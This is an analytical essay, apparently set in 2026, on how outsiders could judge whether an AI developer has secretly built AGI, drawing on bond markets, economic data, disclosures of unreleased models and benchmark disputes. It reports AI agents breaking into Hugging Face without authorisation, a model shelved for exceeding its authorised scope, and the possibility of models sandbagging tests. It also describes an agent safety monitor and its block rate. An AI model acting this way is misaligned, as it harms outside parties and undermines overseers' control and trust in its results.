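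In March 2026 the 30-year real rate in the United States was 2.75%. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. He said rates could help rule out 30% growth in the near future, but even 5% growth would be hard to detect from them. By 23 November the rate had reached 3.19%, according to aktiencheck.de's *US-Anleihen* (2026). The ten-year real rate was 2.78%, up about a percentage point in a year but well below its peak of 4.41% in January 2000.

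Investors may have become more optimistic about AI, but they also had other reasons to demand higher rates. *AI-buumi imee pääomaa velkamarkkinoilta* (2026), from the Finnish investment site Salkunrakentaja, reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already issued nearly $220 billion of bonds that year, compared with about $108 billion in all of 2025. The American government was also borrowing heavily, with an expected deficit of $1.9 trillion. Traders expected the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to raise rates in December, partly because inflation was high. aktiencheck.de's *US-Anleihen* reports that the Fed's vice chair, Philip Jefferson, said the construction of AI infrastructure was adding to demand and inflation. Building data centres can therefore raise interest rates whether or not it leads to AGI.

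### How do bonds react to new models?

Looking at particular days can remove some of these other influences. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examined American government bonds around 30 dates on which leading AI companies released major models. The simple theory predicts that long-term yields, the returns investors demand on bonds, will rise if new models make investors expect faster growth or extinction. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

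Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus forecasts to divide the releases into 17 that coincided with the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moving closer and 13 that coincided with it moving further away. Yields fell mainly around the first group. So investors seem to have reacted to good news about AI progress, but yields moved in the opposite direction from the one Chow and colleagues predict.

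Taken literally, a simple model of the bond market implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), the first version of the paper, explains that prices can't show whether investors had extinction or extreme abundance in mind, because a bond has no value to its owner if everyone is dead or if everyone has everything they want. Yields could also fall while growth expectations rise, for example if AI enriches wealthy people who put much of their money into safe bonds.

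The statistical evidence is moderately strong. Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the falls by drawing random dates from the same years 5,000 times. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, the probability of a result at least this extreme was about 4%, after adjusting for the number of bonds tested. For a 30-day window it was 13%, too high to rule out chance by the usual standard.

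Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the releases of closed models and rose by about as much around those of open models, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast closer and those that moved it further away. This makes it harder to read the falls as a response to news about AGI. Investors may care more about who will profit from a model than about how capable it is.

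Even if the average effect is real, nobody could use it to detect one secret model. A mid-November *US-Anleihen* article (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose by 0.25 points in four trading days, mostly because traders expected tougher action from the Federal Reserve. That rise is more than twice the average movement around a model release.

Bond prices also reflect what investors believe, which may have little to do with what anyone has built. If 50 people at a company know about an AGI and none of them talks about it or trades on it, bond prices won't change. Investors who wrongly expect AGI next year could move prices a lot. In an earlier post, Chow and colleagues acknowledged that low rates could mean either that transformative AI was far off or that markets were badly underestimating it.

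### How much does weak economic data count against AGI?

Whether AGI would show up in economic data depends on how long it has existed. Suppose an outsider gives a 10% chance that some company built one in the past six months. Even if one had, growth, productivity and employment would almost certainly still look ordinary, so the outsider might put the probability of ordinary data at 97% with a new AGI and 99% without one. Seeing ordinary data then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which lowers the estimate from 10% to 9.8%.

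The same data would be stronger evidence against an AGI that companies had been using widely for four years. By then there might be tens of millions of AI workers, as in the example above. If the probability of weak data were only 15% in that case, an initial estimate of 10% would fall to 1.7%. Someone who agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the speed of adoption might put the probability of weak data at 60%, and the estimate would then fall only to 6.3%.

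A developer could also have built an AGI four years ago and kept it to itself. Suppose the outsider thinks there is a 30% chance of that secrecy, given an AGI that old, and that weak data would then be 90% likely. The probability of weak data given a four-year-old AGI is 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 90%, or 37.5%, so the outsider's estimate falls from 10% to about 4%. Most of that 4% is the possibility that the developer kept the AGI to itself, which economic data can do little to rule out.

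## How would the traces of AGI differ from those of an unreleased frontier model?

By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed models stronger than the ones they sold. It was less clear whether any of these models was an AGI. A strong model that fell short of AGI would also need a large data centre, and it might also prove a famous theorem and leave the economic statistics unchanged, so these traces are of little help in telling it from an AGI.

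### How outsiders learned about unreleased models in 2026

Outsiders have usually learned about unreleased frontier models from the developers themselves. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. About 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, got access through a closed programme, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that it was the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer had initially withheld from the public altogether. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's next large model, Spud, from an interview with the company's president. Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was marketing, or a cover for having too few chips to offer the models to everyone. Either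 would explain why a company withheld a model that was nowhere near AGI.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a stronger model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than Mythos had been earlier that year. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 was probably one of many.

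The published scores suggest that Model 2 was not an AGI. On CoBench, Anthropic's own test based on its research work, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's human researchers succeeded 85% of the time on the same test, according to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026). A system that can do nearly all professional work should not be so far behind the professionals in its developer's field. This is one private test, but Anthropic had little reason to understate the result.

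The timing of these disclosures would let a company keep a finished model secret for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report Anthropic published on 14 August covered only the period up to 15 July. Such reports appear every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If Anthropic had finished a model on 16 July, it could have waited four to seven months to disclose it in the next report.

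In practice, the public heard about the next two models sooner. In November METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic that mentioned Models 3 and 4. Anthropic had finished training Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with revealing a lot in August that it did not have to disclose, but his favourable view assumes that it did not leave out the worst without saying so.

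On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that it was holding the model back to allow more time, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). A day earlier it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). Customers could therefore use models with a higher version number than the one OpenAI considered unready. The shelving is weak evidence about AGI, because a model can stray outside its instructions without being able to do most professional jobs.

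The broadest account so far is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published on 24 November. It relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased ones could be released safely. Some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

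The article also says that no internal model has yet fulfilled AI leaders' long-standing prediction that the technology would "far surpass human intellect in virtually every field". This is a much higher standard than AGI under the working definition, so the statement, if correct, rules out superintelligence but not AGI at either company.

Even the developers may not know whether they have built AGI or just another frontier model. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. In February, it had based its judgement of how well its models could automate research primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its August report that its models might have stronger hidden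 abilities than it believes.

### How long do incidents take to come out?

Outsiders learned about some unreleased models from the damage they did. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible. The attack's dates come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report. The table compares the attack with two other reported incidents, one involving Medicare, the American public health insurance programme.

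| Incident | When it happened | When it came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 5 days to disclosure, 9 to attribution |
| Medicare | 18 June | The government learned of it on 10 September | 84 days |
| Google | May | Confirmation came in September | About four months |

Hugging Face noticed the attack within days, but OpenAI worked out whose agents had carried it out. An outsider who sees an intrusion may therefore have to wait for the developer to admit responsibility before treating the intrusion as evidence about a particular system.

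The delays in the table are probably shorter than average, because a table compiled in November 2026 leaves out any recent incident that takes a year to come out. The delays also make a period without reports less reassuring. If news of an intrusion typically takes three months to emerge, a lack of reports is almost no evidence about a system that a company finished last month.

An intrusion also doesn't show whether the system behind it was an AGI, because a model that was expert at breaking into computers but very bad at drafting contracts could carry one out. METR's August investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the Hugging Face attack. That number is alarming for security, but it depends partly on how many copies OpenAI was running.

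### What would each kind of system leave behind?

The next table compares the traces to expect from an AGI with those of a strong unreleased model that is not an AGI. The entries are judgements, since nobody has a confirmed AGI to observe.

| Trace | Strong unreleased model | AGI | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large data centre | Expected | Expected | Hardly |
| Proof of a famous conjecture | Plausible | Somewhat more plausible | Weakly |
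| Intrusion by AI agents | Plausible | Plausible | Hardly |
| Leaks about a remarkable model | Common | Common | Hardly |
| Competent work in many professions | Good in some, poor in others | Competent in nearly all | Yes, if one system did all the work |
| Unfamiliar work | Improves mainly when the developer retrains it | Improves by doing the job | Yes, if nobody replaced the model |
| Weeks of work without steering | Eventually makes a mistake that a person must fix | About as reliable as a professional | Yes, with records of human help |
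| The developer's hiring | Slows mainly in programming and research | Could slow in every office job | Moderately |
| The developer's research pace | Rises | Rises, perhaps much more | Weakly, unless the rise is enormous |
| The developer's use of computing | Many copies doing research | Copies doing every kind of office work | Moderately, but outsiders see little of it |

Most of the traces that distinguish AGI from an unreleased frontier model are hard to observe from outside. An outsider can photograph a data centre without permission, but needs the developer's records to know whether someone had to help the system partway through a task.

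### Breadth, learning and unsteered work

Breadth can be strong evidence even when each individual success is weak evidence. Imagine that outsiders give a system one substantial job in each of 20 occupations. A strong but uneven model has an 80% chance of doing each job competently, and an AGI has a 98% chance. If the results are independent, the chances of succeeding at all 20 are

0.80^20 ≈ 1.2% for the strong model

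0.98^20 ≈ 67% for the AGI

A single success is only 1.2 times as likely from the AGI as from the frontier model, but 20 successes out of 20 are almost 60 times as likely. The real factor would be smaller because the successes aren't independent, since the same skill at planning and writing tends to help a model succeed at many jobs.

The 20 successes must also come from one system. In 2026, unreleased models helped prove theorems and broke into computers, and Claude models wrote a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Because these were different models from two companies, crediting all of this work to "AI" would suggest a system with broader abilities than any of them showed.

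Prior training can look like learning, as Chollet warned, so the best test is a job for which no training data could have existed, such as following the internal procedures of a company founded last month. New employees are usually slow in their first week and reliable after a few months, and an AGI should improve in a similar way while it works. A frontier model whose harness keeps notes might also improve a little, so outsiders would want to see whether the system ever became as good as a competent employee.

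Outside observers would also need to know that the developer had not replaced the model without saying so. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October. If a service built on its internal models improved over those months, the entire improvement might have come from switching to newer models.

Long periods without steering are informative because the chance of a serious mistake grows with time. A serious mistake here is one the system can't fix by itself, since professionals also make small mistakes all the time and fix them. A system with a 5% chance of a serious mistake each day has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting through 20 working days without one. If the daily chance is 0.5%, that rises to about 90%. A month without a serious mistake is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely with the more reliable system, so outsiders would want to see several such months.

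Work that an AI does without human steering must also span many kinds of task to point to AGI rather than an unreleased frontier model. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and OpenAI had not authorised it, but all the work was of one kind.

Some published figures can be mistaken for measures of independence. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. If those decisions were spread evenly, each agent made about 1,100 a day and had one blocked roughly every six weeks. But the monitor is designed to stop dangerous actions and could allow a badly designed experiment to run for a week, so the low rate of blocking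 isn't evidence that the agents worked competently.

### Would the developer behave differently?

A company with an AGI would need fewer people for office work, and which roles it stopped hiring for would be more informative than how many people it hired. If vacancies disappeared only in programming and research, a model specialised in those fields would explain it. An AGI should also reduce the need for accountants, lawyers and recruiters. Job advertisements are public, so outsiders can check which vacancies have disappeared.

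This hiring pattern could still be misleading. A fast-growing company might keep hiring in every department because each employee who directs AI workers has become more valuable. A company with something to hide could advertise jobs it doesn't mean to fill. According to 新智元, Anthropic wrote in its August report that its models had not yet replaced its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones.

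A developer might also move chips from customers to internal work if an AGI was worth more to it in-house. Outsiders might then notice higher prices, stricter usage limits or products that went without updates, although a chip shortage would have the same effects. The computing figures that Anthropic published in September don't help here because they show how much of its research computing went to safety work, about 6% in one week of July, rather than how it divided computing between internal use and customers.

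### What do Anthropic's research figures suggest?

There is better data on research pace than on hiring or computing. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

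Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. It at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of the measured work reached AL5. Anthropic based its index of this work on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

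The absence of AL5 work is evidence that Anthropic did not have an AGI in August. An AGI could do nearly all of this research without steering, so a company that had one would probably let it do some. If the chance of finding no AL5 work is 20% with an AGI and 95% with a strong model that falls short of AGI, the likelihood ratio is 0.21, and a prior probability of 10% for AGI falls to 2.3%.

That calculation may overstate the evidence against AGI, because the scale measures how people use Claude rather than what it can do. A cautious company might supervise every task, and its AGI would then never get above AL4. If the outsider thinks this likely enough to raise the 20% to 50%, the probability of AGI falls only to 5.5%.

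The evidence on pace has changed since the summer. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR then worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

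These two statements are compatible because they describe different things. METR compared the recent rate of improvement with an earlier one and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which is less than double. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain. It also warns that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

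METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless says that Anthropic's models in July had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But the threshold concerns automating AI research, so crossing it would not show that a model could do a tax lawyer's job.

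A doubling of pace fits a strong research model well, but it doesn't rule out AGI, because the slowest steps limit the gain. If waiting for training runs and experiments takes up 30% of a project, an AGI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.3), barely above the top of METR's range.

The number of agents is an argument for the other side. If 30,000 agents work around the clock, they work as many hours as 126,000 people on a 40-hour week. If each had been a competent researcher who needed no direction, progress should have far more than doubled, unless the company lacked the chips to run their experiments. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and a shortage could still slow research. More likely, the agents still depended heavily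 on people. METR was told that AI mainly assisted with research and made few fully autonomous contributions.

Anthropic employees' impressions would have been misleading. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. If the polls had leaked, they might have convinced many outsiders that Anthropic had AGI.

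Outsiders could hardly have detected the acceleration. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that the scores of released models are compatible with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help others go faster.

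### A worked example with three possibilities

The earlier calculations compared AGI with one alternative at a time. A more realistic calculation allows for three possibilities: the developer has nothing better than its public models, it has a stronger unreleased model that is not an AGI, or it has an AGI. To update all three, an outsider multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to 100%.

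Take an invented developer with priors of 30%, 65% and 5%. It announces that its AI has proved a famous conjecture, and the proof is correct. If the chances of this are 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5, the probability of AGI becomes

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.30 × 0.02 + 0.65 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.226 ≈ 11%

An independent auditor then confirms that one of the developer's systems did a month of competent work across many occupations without human steering. The chance of this might be 0.001 if the developer has only the public models, 0.05 if it has an unreleased frontier model, and 0.7 if it has an AGI. The last figure is below 1 because an AGI's owner might never agree to such an audit.

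| | Only public models | Stronger unreleased model | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 30% | 65% | 5% |
| Chance of the proof | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| After the proof | 2.7% | 86.3% | 11.1% |
| Chance of the audited month | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| After both | 0.02% | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The proof mostly rules out the possibility that the developer has only its public models. It raises the probability of a stronger unreleased model from 65% to 86%, a much larger gain in percentage points than the gain for AGI. Evidence that did nothing except rule out the public models could raise the probability of AGI to at most 5 ÷ 70, or about 7%. Axios's report of 24 November is close to this kind of evidence, because a very strong model would probably alarm employees whether or not it was an AGI.

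The audited month is much stronger evidence because an AGI is 14 times as likely to pass it as the stronger unreleased model. This ratio assumes that a system short of AGI has a 0.05 chance of passing. Such a system might pass because the developer picked occupations that suited it, or because the auditor missed some human help. If that chance were 0.2, the probability of AGI after both observations would be only 31%.

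The 64% figure also depends on the proof and the audit being independent, given what the developer has. They probably aren't, because "stronger unreleased model" covers everything from a slight improvement to a near-AGI, and a model that can prove a famous conjecture is likely to be towards the upper end. Suppose half of such models are weaker, with chances of 0.1 for the proof and 0.01 for the month, and half are stronger, with chances of 0.5 and 0.09. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.05, but the proof makes a stronger model more likely than a weaker one. The probability of AGI after both observations then falls to 54%.

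The result also depends on the prior. With the original likelihoods, an outsider who started with 1% for AGI and 69% for a stronger unreleased model would reach only 25% for AGI after the same proof and audit.

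## Can outside tests settle a claim of AGI?

The audited month of work in that example is hypothetical. When two executives suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, outsiders had to judge the claim mainly from benchmark scores.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He thought people might later decide that AGI began with this model. Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, made the same complaint about Huang within hours, according to Forrester's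 *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

Until April 2026, Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute a claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI was paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and the payments would have ended once OpenAI reached AGI. Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of OpenAI, reports that the companies then changed the contract so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of what the technology can do. By September, Brockman could announce an AGI era without affecting the payments.

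### What did Astra score on ARC-AGI-3?

OpenAI's most striking evidence was a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, first tested the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people, so taking more actions to solve a game lowers the score.

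ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result with the Standard harness.

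The two harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). OpenAI had complained about such memory limits in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh after every action, and it could no longer see its oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

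Which score is fairer depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. For that purpose, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right to compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%, rather than with the 99.9% from the other harness, as the press often had. But the working definition of AGI refers to a whole system, and a customer can use the same memory features that OpenAI used. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The 99.9% therefore seems the better figure for judging what the system can do.

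Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, may be respectable by human standards. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The comparison is rough because Astra's score came from a different set of games, which ARC Prize keeps semi-private. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline was the median among players who finished the level, so it excludes anyone who gave up.

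ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch post as the best model his organisation had ever tested. But ARC Prize had said when it released the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

The score may also be weak evidence about Astra in particular. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, went from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Nvidia designed that harness around these games, the result is weak evidence of Opus 5's abilities. If it didn't, a model that neither Brockman nor Huang had called AGI could already do what Astra did. If a strong frontier model with a good harness had a 90% chance of a near-perfect score and an AGI had a 99% chance, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, and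 such a score would raise a 10% probability of AGI to about 11%.

### How well did Astra do professional work?

Tests of office work are more relevant to the working definition than a puzzle game, which bears little resemblance to accountancy or law. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for Astra: 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer; 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional tasks; and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which involves completing multistep business workflows across several applications. Astra's AutomationBench score was a large improvement on Sol's 13.3%, but it still failed more than half the tasks.

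These failures count against the claim that Astra can do nearly all professional work. They would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had published the scores of competent professionals on the same tasks. Benchmark designers tend to choose hard tasks, because easy ones don't separate one model from another, and people might also fail many of the hard ones.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found little overall improvement. On its Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, Astra scored 61 at launch. Sol had the same score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored five points higher. Artificial Analysis soon changed the tasks in the index, and on version 4.3, announced on 7 September, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with 53. The models had not changed in those few days, so most of the change in scores must have come from the choice of tasks.

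The individual results were mixed as well. According to The Next Web, Astra gained about 80 Elo points on long projects that require professional knowledge and lost about as many on a test weighted by economic value. Elo ratings come from chess and rank players by their results against one another. The expected share of wins for the higher-rated side is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−80/400)) ≈ 61%

So judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 61% of the time on the first test, and Sol's about 61% of the time on the second. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* names GDPval-AA v2, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, as one test on which Astra fell behind Sol. Astra also did worse than Sol at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. Specialising a general model can easily make it worse at other tasks, but an AGI should at least be competent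 in all these areas.

GDPval-AA is based on GDPval, which OpenAI created in 2025 to test economically valuable work. Tech Trenches reports that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch announcement and its system card, the document that describes a model's testing. No other OpenAI benchmark is closer to the charter's definition of AGI, so leaving it out was odd for a company announcing an AGI era. The score may have been disappointing, or OpenAI may have come to prefer newer tests. The newsletter also acknowledges that GDPval consists of single tasks rather than jobs held over months, so even a very high score would have been weak evidence of AGI.

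OpenAI also changed its published numbers after the launch. According to The Next Web, a Fortune reporter compared saved copies of the announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, appeared first as 4.2%, then as 2%, then as 4.2% again. A draft sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is what Astra scored at maximum effort, while the later figure matches its score at high effort. The higher number may therefore just be the best of six runs. That choice hardly matters here, but it matters much more on tests where results vary widely and the company doesn't say how many runs it did. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test.

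### Which tests of AGI have people proposed?

The AGI Society compared Astra against many tests that researchers have proposed, and concluded that no generally accepted test of AGI exists. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. The Society had results for that test only from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried several of the others on Astra.

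Some of the proposed tests wouldn't show whether a system meets the working definition. The coffee test, as Scientific American describes it, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A robot could fail because of clumsy hands, and an AI could be a good accountant without having hands. Nils Nilsson's employment test, which checks whether machines can do the jobs that people are paid for, fits the definition much better.

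The AGI Society also notes that Astra did not find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI said a more capable internal model found it and Astra then helped to formalise and check it, so only the work on formalising and checking the proof is evidence about Astra.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, listed ten tasks as part of a bet about where AI would be at the end of 2027. They said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. An ordinary professional could do several of them, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases or explaining the plot of a new film. But three of the ten are writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery.

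Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. This criticism is fair if failing the test is meant to show that a system isn't AGI, because a system that only matched competent professionals at everything could do the other seven tasks and still miss the pass mark of eight. The list is more useful for confirming AGI, because few narrow systems could do eight of the tasks. But experts could argue for years about whether a screenplay deserved an Oscar, and the list leaves out most occupations.

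*Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) takes the opposite approach and proposes a test that can only rule AGI out. Šprogar lists twelve requirements that he thinks any general intelligence must meet, with a test for each. A system that fails any of them is not an AGI, but passing them all doesn't prove that a system is one, because the tests are public and it might have been built to pass them. Šprogar acknowledges this weakness.

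It is hard to show that Šprogar's requirements are necessary for AGI. One requirement is that a system start learning with no knowledge of its environment, so a system that already had knowledge from earlier training would fail no matter how well it did people's jobs. Failing his test is therefore evidence against AGI only for someone who already accepts his theory of intelligence. Failing any test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model may detect the test and deliberately underperform.

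### Does the existing evidence already show general intelligence?

Some researchers think outsiders don't need a new test because the evidence already available is enough. Chen, Belkin and colleagues made this argument in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature in February 2026, seven months before Astra. They begin by rejecting requirements they consider unfair. They argue that a machine shouldn't have to avoid all mistakes or master every subject, since no person does, and that a mind could be generally intelligent without working like a human one.

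They then propose to judge machines as we judge each other, by looking at successively harder evidence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, summarises their three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
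- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading language models already meet the first two tiers. In a 2025 experiment, for example, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. Few humans reach the third tier, so Chen and colleagues don't think a machine should have to.

The parity argument is a good reply to people who reject every AI system for making some silly mistake. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he strongly doubted Astra could do every trivial thing an eight-year-old can. He may well be right, but a competent lawyer can also fail at things that children find easy. Under the working definition, AGI must be able to do nearly all professional work, so a few odd failures wouldn't settle whether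 Astra qualifies.

A more serious objection is that the tiers don't measure one property. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that a series of tests can establish general intelligence only if each one measures the ability it is meant to measure, and that passing several different tests isn't evidence of a single underlying ability. Like Chollet, they also object that a test score mixes a system's capacity to learn with what it has already seen in training.

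Inferring wider ability from test scores works well for people because their abilities tend to go together. We can be almost certain that someone who wins a mathematics olympiad and holds a good conversation can also learn to run a small office, because we have met many such people and know roughly what else they can do. We have no comparable experience with language models. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, although it could discuss almost any academic subject, and no clever human has that combination. The tiers are therefore good evidence of the abilities they test but much weaker evidence of other abilities.

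*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, cites an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. Under the working definition, a difference in how answers are reached matters only if it affects the work. This one clearly would, because an auditor who never admits to being unsure is not competent, even if most of the audits are right.

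Their reply is less convincing where it plays down AI's mathematical results as fast recombination of known techniques. They were writing about isolated open problems, some obscure, months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

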